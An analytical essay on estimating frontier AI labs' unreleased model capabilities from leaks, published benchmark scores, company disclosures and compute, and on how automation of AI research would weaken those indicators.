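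The first public trace came on the evening of 26 March, 30 days after staff began using the model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a data store that anyone could search. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the company's publishing software made each uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Nearly 3,000 unpublished files were exposed.

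Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers and called the model "a step change". After that, further reports of the leak added no evidence that the model existed. Two security researchers had each located the files, but in the same data store. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that two versions of the draft later surfaced, with the same text but different names for the model.

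The model's capability was much less certain. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model and described it as larger than the Opus models, very expensive to run and "dramatically" better than Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft gave no scores, and the reports did not reveal how Anthropic's own staff were using the model.

An analyst could have weighed an ordinary lead of 3 points, the middle of the lag-based range, against a large lead of 7. A 20% prior for the large lead would have been generous, since no main release by OpenAI or Anthropic after GPT-5 had gained more than 5.4 points. Three signs in the draft favored the large lead: the strong wording, the new tier above Opus, and the plan to release the model slowly because of its cybersecurity risk. If the signs were independent and each was three times as likely under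 a large lead as under an ordinary one, they would raise the probability of a large lead to 87% and the expected lead from 3.8 to 6.5 points. But all three came from one document that Anthropic had written for customers. Counting them as one trace with the same ratio raises the probability to 43% and the expected lead to 4.7 points.

The lead turned out to be large, so treating the signs as independent would have given the better answer in this case. In the same week, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised staff a massive jump. Spud was probably GPT-5.5, which came out four weeks later and scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-5.4. Similar enthusiasm preceded a large step at Anthropic and an ordinary one at OpenAI, so a ratio of 3 for such wording is probably too high.

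### 7 April 2026: published scores

Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview, a technical and safety document, 42 days after staff began using the model. The card gave outsiders the date of first internal use and a table of scores. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult changes to real software projects, Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, against 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

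The ECI formula can turn such scores into points. A benchmark's difficulty cancels out when the same benchmark is used for both models, which leaves

lead = [ln(s₂ ÷ (1 − s₂)) − ln(s₁ ÷ (1 − s₁))] ÷ α

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores and α is the benchmark's slope. For SWE-bench Pro the top line comes to 1.12. Epoch AI's two example benchmarks, the shallow one and the steep one, have slopes of about 0.08 and 0.20. If SWE-bench Pro's slope lies between them, the lead was 5 to 14 points. The same arithmetic run backwards tests the estimate of 1 March. A lead of 1.2 to 4.7 points predicts a SWE-bench Pro score between 56% and 75%, so the actual score was just above the top of the range.

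Other benchmarks in Anthropic's table imply different leads:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Implied lead in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 80.8% | 93.9% | 6 to 16 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder changes to real software | 53.4% | 77.8% | 5 to 14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 65.4% | 82% | 4 to 11 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert academic questions | 40.0% | 56.8% | 3 to 8 |
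| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.3% | 94.5% | 2 to 6 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 72.7% | 79.6% | 2 to 5 |

The medians of the low and high ends are about 4 and 10 points. The largest gain in Anthropic's table was on a school mathematics olympiad, where the score rose from 42.3% to 97.6%, but that test has only six problems. Anthropic made all these measurements itself. It checked whether the model had memorized solutions to the three main SWE-bench tests and found that removing suspect problems narrowed the margin over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

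On the day the scores appeared, an outside forecast, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026), predicted a time horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. It fitted the time horizons of 14 reasoning models to their combined benchmark scores. A month later, METR reported that an early version had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so the forecast was not too high but may have been too low. The lag-based estimate for 1 March was 14 to 24 hours, starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and a four-month doubling time.

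Anthropic released a model of this class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Fable 5's ECI score of 162.5 implies that Mythos Preview led Opus 4.6 by at most about 7 points.

| Date | New evidence | Estimated lead over Opus 4.6 (ECI points) | Lead according to later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None; past lags only | 1 to 5 | About 3, for the early version |
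| 27 March | Leaked draft and confirmation | About 5 | 3 to 7 |
| 7 April | Published scores | 4 to 10 | Up to about 7 |

The 3-point figure for the early version is inferred from its cybersecurity performance, which was about as good as that of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2 on the general index, 2.9 points above Opus 4.6. If the early version also matched GPT-5.5 in other subjects, the 1 March estimate was right for the model that staff had on that day.

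The estimate was too low for the model Anthropic had by April, mainly because progress sped up. Fable 5 came out 100 days (3.3 months) after 1 March, within the assumed lag of one to four months, but Anthropic's best public score rose over those 100 days at about 26 points a year instead of 14.

### The dispute over the size of the jump

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measured the jump in cybersecurity alone, combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index with a method adapted from the ECI. It found that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

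People disagreed about the model's general capability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that readers had drawn too much from METR's time-horizon graph. According to a 2026 ClawdBytes summary with the same title, he objected that METR's headline figure requires only a 50% success rate, and that on the ECI the model was in line with earlier progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter post that also used the ECI, concluded that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months.

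Much of this disagreement may be about the starting point. Mythos Preview appeared two months after Opus 4.6, and a 7-point lead over that model is about six months of progress at 14 points a year. But Opus 4.6 was itself behind the trend. A line that starts at GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 and rises 14 points a year reaches 157 on the day Anthropic released Opus 4.6, 1.7 points above that model's score, and 159.3 by 7 April. Even if Mythos Preview was as good as Fable 5, it was only 3.2 points above the line on that date, or less than three months ahead. The lower end of Fable 5's 90% interval is also 159.3. So Mythos Preview could be a large step for Anthropic but a modest one for the frontier as a whole, perhaps within the margin of error.

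Anthropic's calculation was just as sensitive to the starting point. It fitted one line to its models' scores before a chosen release and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Depending on which of three releases it chose, progress after the release was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Few benchmarks are hard enough for a model at Mythos Preview's level, so its score had a wide margin of error.

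The cybersecurity dispute also arose because testers had used two versions of the model. Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the April version, which Anthropic gave to its partners, was much stronger. *How good is Mythos?* compared results from the UK's AI Security Institute and put Mythos Preview only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, by 3 to 2, with very wide uncertainty. At that point no model had completed the institute's harder simulated network. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

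Many of the tests that first compared the two companies' models were also nearly saturated. Mythos Preview solved every problem it attempted in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, so Cybench could show at most a small lead. The larger lead appeared once researchers had harder tests.

Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding vulnerabilities than in writing programs that exploit them. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much computing. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

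The general index matters most for estimating the internal frontier, and on that index the evidence suggests a lead of up to three months over the public trend in April. An outsider who applied the seven-month cybersecurity figure to all of Anthropic's work would have overestimated the lead by a factor of two or more.

### What each trace costs to hide and to fake

Combining traces also requires judging which ones a company could have hidden or faked. The table roughly rates how hard it would be for a company with a stronger model to hide each trace, and for a company without one to produce it.

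| Trace | Cost to hide | Cost to fake | When outsiders see it | What it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power | High for the building, low for who uses it | High: about $12 billion per gigawatt even without servers | Often months before the site runs | Upper limit on capability |
| Chip spending in company accounts | High: suppliers report it too | High: legal penalties | Months after the spending | Upper limit on capability |
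| Job advertisements | Low: recruit privately | Low | Before the model exists | The company's plans |
| Missing papers | Low: keep publishing minor results | Low: stop publishing | Months to a year | Which subjects the company values |
| Release timing | Low | Medium: the company needs a product to release | Weeks to months | Weak evidence on existence |
| Leaked documents | Low, until somebody makes a mistake | Low, but later tests can expose it | 30 days for Mythos Preview | Existence |
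| Employees' accounts | Medium, and higher with more staff | Medium: several people must lie | Weeks to months | Existence and use |
| Company safety reports | Low: internal models seldom need a public one | Medium: false statements can be illegal | Two to six weeks for Mythos Preview and Model 2 | All three, in the company's words |
| Published proofs and similar results | Low: don't publish | High for the result, low for how little help the model had | When the company chooses | Best performance in one field |
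| Incidents | Low unless there is an outside victim | High | Eight days to four months | Existence and use |
| Assessment by outsiders with inside access | Low: refuse access or redact | High | One to fourteen weeks | All three |

Most traces that reveal something about a particular model are easy to hide. Leaks are a partial exception, because a single mistake by the company can cause one. Nolan lists similar mistakes at Apple, Google, Nintendo and Epic Games, and points out that AI coding tools have made exposed files easier to find.

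### Bluffing and concealment

Bluffing most weakens the evidence from traces that are easy to fake, because one decision can produce several of them. Suppose an analyst sees two traces that are easy to fake and one that is hard to fake, and each appears in 60% of cases with a stronger model and 20% without. If the traces are independent, a 20% estimate that the company has a stronger model rises to 87%. But suppose a quarter of companies, whatever they have in-house, run a publicity campaign that produces both easily faked traces. Both then appear in 52% of cases with a stronger model and 28% without, so their joint likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.9. With the third trace included, the estimate rises only to 58%.

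Concealment makes the absence of a trace less informative. With the same percentages, not finding the trace lowers a 20% estimate to 11%. If companies with a stronger model suppress the trace half the time, it appears in 30% of their cases, and not finding it lowers the estimate only to 18%. Finding the trace is also weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3.

Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate in March 2026, since it was preparing to sell shares, but a staged leak seems unlikely. The exposed files embarrassed a company that was warning the world about cybersecurity, and they included private details that were no use for publicity. Anthropic also knew that METR, Epoch AI and its own partners would test the model, so a false claim would have lasted only weeks. Selective reporting was a greater risk. The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* criticizes a writer for repeating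 that Mythos Preview could exploit Firefox bugs 72% of the time, against 1% for Opus 4.6, without mentioning that the test left out some of the browser's defenses. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card.

For a model that a company never gives to outside testers, nothing would correct the exaggeration in the company's description. An analyst should give that description a likelihood ratio close to one and rely on the lag-based estimate and on traces that are hard to fake.

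The lag-based estimate also limits how much a company can gain by concealment. If Anthropic had set its file permissions correctly and published nothing, outsiders on 7 April would still have expected a lead of 1 to 5 points over Opus 4.6. The true lead was probably no more than about 7 points, so their error would have been a few months of progress at most. The estimate depends on companies disclosing enough past lags, and if they all stopped, it would become less accurate with each generation of models.

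A state can conceal more, because it can silence companies, officials and journalists with one order. An analyst who looked for five traces there, found none and treated each missing trace as independent evidence would lower a 20% estimate to under 1%. If a single order explains why all five are missing, the estimate should fall no further than it would for one missing trace, to between 11% and 18%.

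A state that wants to bluff can do the reverse and release impressive claims through several institutions at once. It could even build data centers without chips. An empty one with working cooling equipment would look the same from above as a full one and cost about a third as much, so outsiders would need evidence of chip deliveries as well as satellite images.

An analyst who discounts everything a state could have hidden or faked is left mostly with hardware and the general pace of progress. Estimates from hardware alone span a range of about 20x in the training compute of the largest run, or 27 ECI points. An outside estimate for a secretive state is therefore several times less precise than one for Anthropic, even when both use an accurate chip count.

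## How reliable the indicators are once AI does much of the research

Most of the methods above rely on patterns from the years when people did the research. Companies hired more staff to go faster, published some of what those staff found, and improved their models at a pace that outsiders could measure a few months later. AI R&D automation, the share of a company's AI research and engineering that its own AI systems carry out, weakens all three patterns. A company could advance much faster with the same staff, the same number of papers and the same release schedule. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that substantial automation could occur "without external visibility", because companies use such systems internally first.

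### A faster pace that outsiders see late

The lag-based estimate multiplies the release lag by the rate of progress, and analysts take that rate from public models. Automation can change the internal rate months before it changes the public one:

| Release lag | Internal pace (ECI points a year) | Progress hidden from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 | 3.5 points |
| 3 months | 28 | 7 points |
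| 7 months | 28 | about 16 points |

Both changes are plausible. METR measured progress at Anthropic in October 2026 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training. An analyst who still used the top row when the bottom row was true would be wrong by nearly 13 points, or about eleven months of progress at the old pace.

Outsiders also see a change in a company's internal pace late, because its public models lag its internal ones. Suppose that the internal pace doubles on 1 January and the lag stays at three months. The public models keep improving at the old rate until 1 April. After that they gain about 1.2 extra points a month, so the excess reaches 3 points, roughly the margin of error on a single top model's score, in mid-June. If the company releases no model in June, outsiders wait longer to detect the change.

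A lengthening lag can hide a speedup almost completely. Suppose that the internal pace doubles on 1 January and that the lag then grows steadily from three months to seven over the year. The internal frontier gains 28 points by the end of December. The public then has only the models that staff were using at the end of May, so the public frontier gains about 15 points, against 14 in an ordinary year. For the first four and a half months, the public pace would fall to about 9 points a year even though the internal pace had doubled.

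One reason to expect both changes together, according to Buck and Anders, is that a company whose AI had put it solidly ahead would feel less competitive pressure to release its models. They also expect gossip between companies to dry up at that stage, and point out that two months of private information would then cover far more progress than it does today.

Past rates of progress did not reliably predict future rates even before companies automated much of their research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% that October. An analyst who projected the existing trend in early 2024 would have underestimated progress over the next two years.

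The gap between internal and public models may also become harder to express as one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimize algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks where it can check its own answers quickly, such as making training code run faster. A company's internal models could then be a year ahead of public ones in AI research and a month ahead in everything else. The gap on a general index such as the ECI would fall somewhere in between and describe neither lead correctly.

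### What automation does to each trace

Headcount at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. A halt in that growth would have been a sign of trouble while people did most of the research, but once agents do much of it, a company's research can speed up even after it stops hiring.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation, but they warn that headcount may stay high or even rise until automation is complete. The remaining human tasks, such as choosing research directions, become more valuable when agents can act on each choice. Suppose that hiring stalls at 30% of companies that are not ahead. Among companies that are ahead thanks to automation, suppose that half still need more people and stall 10%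 of the time, while the other half don't and stall 50% of the time. Companies that are ahead then also stall 30% of the time on average, so the likelihood ratio is one, and a stall is informative only if the analyst already knows how far automation has gone.

Papers used to take researchers' time, so a missing paper could be informative. OpenAI's unreleased model wrote 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an automated system that generated an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. A company could therefore keep publishing minor results on a sensitive subject, with little work from its researchers, while it held back the important ones. In the earlier example of a company that averages six papers a quarter, suppose that only 30% of companies with a secret breakthrough stopped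 publishing, instead of 90%, and the rest published minor papers. The likelihood ratio of a quarter without papers would fall from 8.8 to 3.

Product releases had already stopped tracking the amount of code written, because people still review and ship what AI writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. This follows Amdahl's law, under which the slowest remaining step limits the speed of the whole process. If AI later learns to review code well enough to be trusted, releases could jump after only a slight improvement in the underlying model.

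Automation probably makes leaks rarer and incidents more common. If fewer people work on each project, fewer people know about it and can talk to a reporter. But more agents mean more chances for something to go wrong in public. In more than a billion agent decisions that Anthropic analyzed from August 2026, its monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Outsiders normally hear about an action only if it gets past the monitor and affects someone outside the company. Such incidents will be better evidence of how heavily a company uses its agents than of how capable they are.

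Company reports go out of date faster, since a three-month-old report omits twice as much progress if the internal pace has doubled. Companies also have a new reason to be vague. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear that governments would intervene.

### Why computing power decides the size of the effect

How much faster a company could go depends largely on whether its researchers can do more with the same chips. AI research needs labor, to think of ideas and write code, and computing power, to test them. Economists often describe such a process with a CES production function, whose name stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

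research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ governs how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose that compute and labor both start at 1, and that agents then multiply research labor by 30 while the compute for experiments stays fixed. If the two are poor substitutes, with ρ = −1, output becomes

1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/30) ≈ 1.9

Researchers in this case soon have more ideas than they can test, and even unlimited labor would only double output. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, with output equal to the square root of compute times labor. Thirty times the labor then gives √30, or about 5.5, times the output.

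Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), instead of ρ. More labor can make up for scarce compute without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a point if σ is below 1.

| Relationship between compute and labor | σ | Output with 30x the labor | Further gain from doubling compute | ECI points hidden by a 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 0 | 1x | 2x | 3.5 |
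| Poor substitutes | 0.5 | 1.9x | 1.9x | 6 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 5.5x | 1.4x | 14 |
| Good substitutes | 2.58 | 12x | 1.1x | 30 |

The last column assumes that software progress speeds up in proportion to research output. Only software speeds up, and it accounts for about 70% of progress at the recent rates of 3x a year for algorithms and at most 1.6x a year for training compute. These figures describe the start of the acceleration and ignore the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, which would slow progress later. Even so, the same agents on the same chips could leave outsiders 3.5 or 30 points behind, depending only on σ.

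The column on doubling compute shows how useful a chip count is in each case. If compute and labor are poor substitutes, a company can't speed up much without more chips for its experiments, and outsiders can see chips. Two companies with similar fleets would then progress at similar rates, however many agents each ran. If compute and labor are good substitutes, doubling the chips adds only 10%, and a company could pull far ahead of a rival with the same hardware. The earlier range for unpublished algorithms, from no advantage to 50x, might then be too narrow.

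Agents also run on chips, so increasing labor 30-fold requires compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model the number of AI researchers as the compute available for running them, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and divided by the compute each one needs. Chips limit this number, but better algorithms raise the limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that the chips one leading company has today could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reached that level at current running costs.

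### Evidence for and against a compute bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company can easily replace labor with compute, it should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. They found that these companies did, and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes.

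Whitfill and Wu's other version of the test gave the opposite answer. Experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve, so what matters may be how many experiments near the size of its best model a company can afford. When they allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean no substitution.

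Neither result is strong. The data cover 27 company-years, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption matters most for the version that found a bottleneck, because it determines how many large experiments a company could run, one of the two inputs the test is supposed to compare. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

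The best argument for a compute bottleneck is that small experiments can mislead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a comparison at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A researcher with only enough chips for the smaller test would have greatly underestimated its value. Agents also can't shorten a long training run by thinking harder, and the largest runs can take three months or more. A company can get around this in part by repeatedly improving an existing model in post-training, though nobody outside the company knows how much it can gain this way.

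Better researchers, however, waste fewer experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company with enough chips for one large run can do a thousand tests instead. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. AI may also be getting better at choosing what to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

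A disagreement about Anthropic's productivity depends on the same parameter, how well labor substitutes for compute. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the company's view that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40x. Redwood guesses that a 5x speed-up of labor would be enough. With equal weights on compute and labor, 40x the labor gives 1.95x the output if the two are poor substitutes, but in the Cobb-Douglas case 4x the labor is enough to double it. Anthropic's figure therefore fits a much tighter compute bottleneck than Redwood's does.

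Current data can't settle this, because output is similar in both cases while the labor multiplier is small. With four times the labor, output rises to 1.6x if labor and compute are poor substitutes and to 2x under Cobb-Douglas, and measurement errors are at least as large as that gap. The gap is measurable only when agents multiply labor by ten or more, and outsiders would need the answer by then. Some forecasts don't address the question. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes no bottlenecks in training or experimental compute, so its conditions for an explosion can't show whether limited chips would prevent one.

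Until there is better evidence, an analyst should treat chip growth as informative about internal progress but not as a limit on it. If a company's computing for research doubles, faster internal progress becomes more likely in every row of the table. If it stays flat, only the lower two rows allow a large acceleration. The analyst also has to consider the size of the company's largest models, because a company that triples its chips in a year can't run more large experiments if those models also triple in size.

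### What companies report about automation

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index grades work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The share of AL4 work rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

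The index measures who does the work, which is a poor guide to how fast the research goes. If the 26% refers to time, and AI did that part instantly while the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the other 74%, or smaller, since people must supervise the work AI leads.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from its own internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to do the rating. The figure could rise without any change in the work if the model rates generously or if the records mention AI more often than they used to. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and expects the numbers to change if companies agree to slow development, so a future fall might reflect an agreement rather than weaker models.

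OpenAI's claims are harder to compare because they describe a level of skill, while Anthropic's describe a share of work. In an early September update on automating research, which Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Even if two companies each said "a quarter of our research is automated", they could mean different things.

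METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, the newest measurement of pace, is too uncertain to rule out a doubling. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, only direct evidence from inside companies can show how much AI speeds up AI development, and public benchmarks can't. The claim is self-serving, since Anthropic controls such evidence, but the masking effect of a longer lag suggests it is largely right.

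Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up on its own, with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. They estimate the last quantity at 6.5, which means a 15% improvement in algorithms adds about one ECI point. Each additional point must therefore make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive for the extra research to yield at least one more point.

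They estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025. A fourfold gain spread evenly over those 16 points is about 9% a point. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's staff and is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x, which would imply 2% to 4% a point.

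The gain per point could also have risen recently without showing in the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain per point would be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has been increasing and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. However, their estimate of the return to research uses growth rates from before coding agents spread. If research effort now grows fivefold a year and algorithms still improve only threefold, the return falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to about 23%.

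Below this threshold, a company can keep accelerating only by adding chips, data or staff, all of which leave traces, but above it the company can accelerate without adding any of them. In a scenario that Chan, Winter and colleagues consider, progress would speed up tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. This relies on estimates of the return to research from three areas of AI and assumes no other bottleneck. At ten times today's pace, a three-month lag would hide 35 ECI points of progress, more than the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5, which took two years.

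### Replacement indicators and who can see them

If AI does much of the research, the obvious thing to measure is how much AI a company uses on itself. Most measures of this kind are invisible from outside, and the visible ones have other explanations:

| Indicator | What else could change it | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computing used by in-house agents | Cheaper models; agents that do other work | Only if the company publishes it |
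| Tokens used internally | Longer reasoning; waste | Only if the company publishes it |
| Number of agents running | How the company defines an agent | Only if the company publishes it |
| Capacity withheld from customers | Demand that grows faster than chip supply | Yes, through usage limits, prices and waiting lists |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Chip prices; larger training runs | Partly, from the accounts of listed companies |
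| Number of researchers | Funding; the stage automation has reached | Roughly, from professional networks |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of capability | Better data; larger training runs | Partly, and one release lag late |
| Share of internal AI use that runs on unreleased models | Safety restrictions on those models | Only if the company publishes it |

The amount of compute that agents use is the best of these indicators in principle, because agents can't work without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. OpenAI didn't give the share itself. Since it can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended at 2% or at 80%. Cunningham and colleagues assume that spending on agents is still small next to salaries and experiments,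 but they found no data on it for any company. Financial accounts don't help, since Anthropic's don't separate internal use from training and research.

Token counts are easier to inflate, because a model can use ten times as many tokens to reach the same answer. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20x while output rose about 1.7x. An AI company has even less reason to limit token use, since it pays only to run its own models. A rising token count therefore shows that staff rely on AI more, but the analyst would have to guess how much work they get from it.

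Agent counts have the same weakness. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any given time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, but some may have been running experiments for hours while others waited for a test to finish. A monthly series counted the same way would be more useful than a single figure. Comparing Anthropic with other leading companies would also require an agreed definition of an agent.

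Outsiders can see when a company tightens usage limits or delays a product while its chip fleet grows. The company may be saving chips for its own agents, or it may have more demand than it can serve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, and Anthropic told investors that it has more demand than it can serve. Suppose that rationing is 70% likely at a company that is diverting chips to in-house agents and 50% likely at one that isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so seeing rationing raises a 20% estimate that the company is diverting chips to 26%. Rationing would be stronger evidence if rivals with similar demand and hardware were not rationing too.

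Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI R&D automation and its effects, most of which only companies can collect. These include surveys of how staff use AI in major decisions, records of how researchers spend their time, and lists of what agents may do without approval. For outside organizations, they recommend starting with researcher headcount and how computing power is divided. They also suggest computing's share of research spending, which should rise as agents replace salaried staff. An older estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, so the computing share has room to rise. But it would also rise if a company trained a larger model.

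Many of the 14 metrics lag because they record automation that has already happened. They may also miss the most important change, when AI takes over the last step that depends on people. A company could automate nearly everything but still need people for one step, such as setting research direction, so its metrics would be high while progress was ordinary. Automating that step might then speed up progress sharply while barely moving the metrics.

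*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct measure of the internal frontier. Companies would publish the proportion of their internal AI use that runs on internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. The paper's definition of such models includes some that customers can also buy, so a figure meant to estimate the gap between internal and public models should count only unreleased ones. A rise from 5% to 60% would then show that staff had a model they preferred to anything on sale. Charnock and colleagues accept that this disclosure could reveal a new training run to competitors and push them to move faster, and they suggest giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors.

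Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers could easily learn about the compute bottleneck by asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. The question probably needs larger numbers. If labor and compute have equal weights, twice the labor gives 1.33x the output when the two are poor substitutes and 1.41x in the Cobb-Douglas case, a difference too small for managers to judge. Ten times the labor gives 1.8x and 3.2x. Outsiders could ask the tenfold question of people who recently left these companies, who could answer without revealing anything about a particular model.
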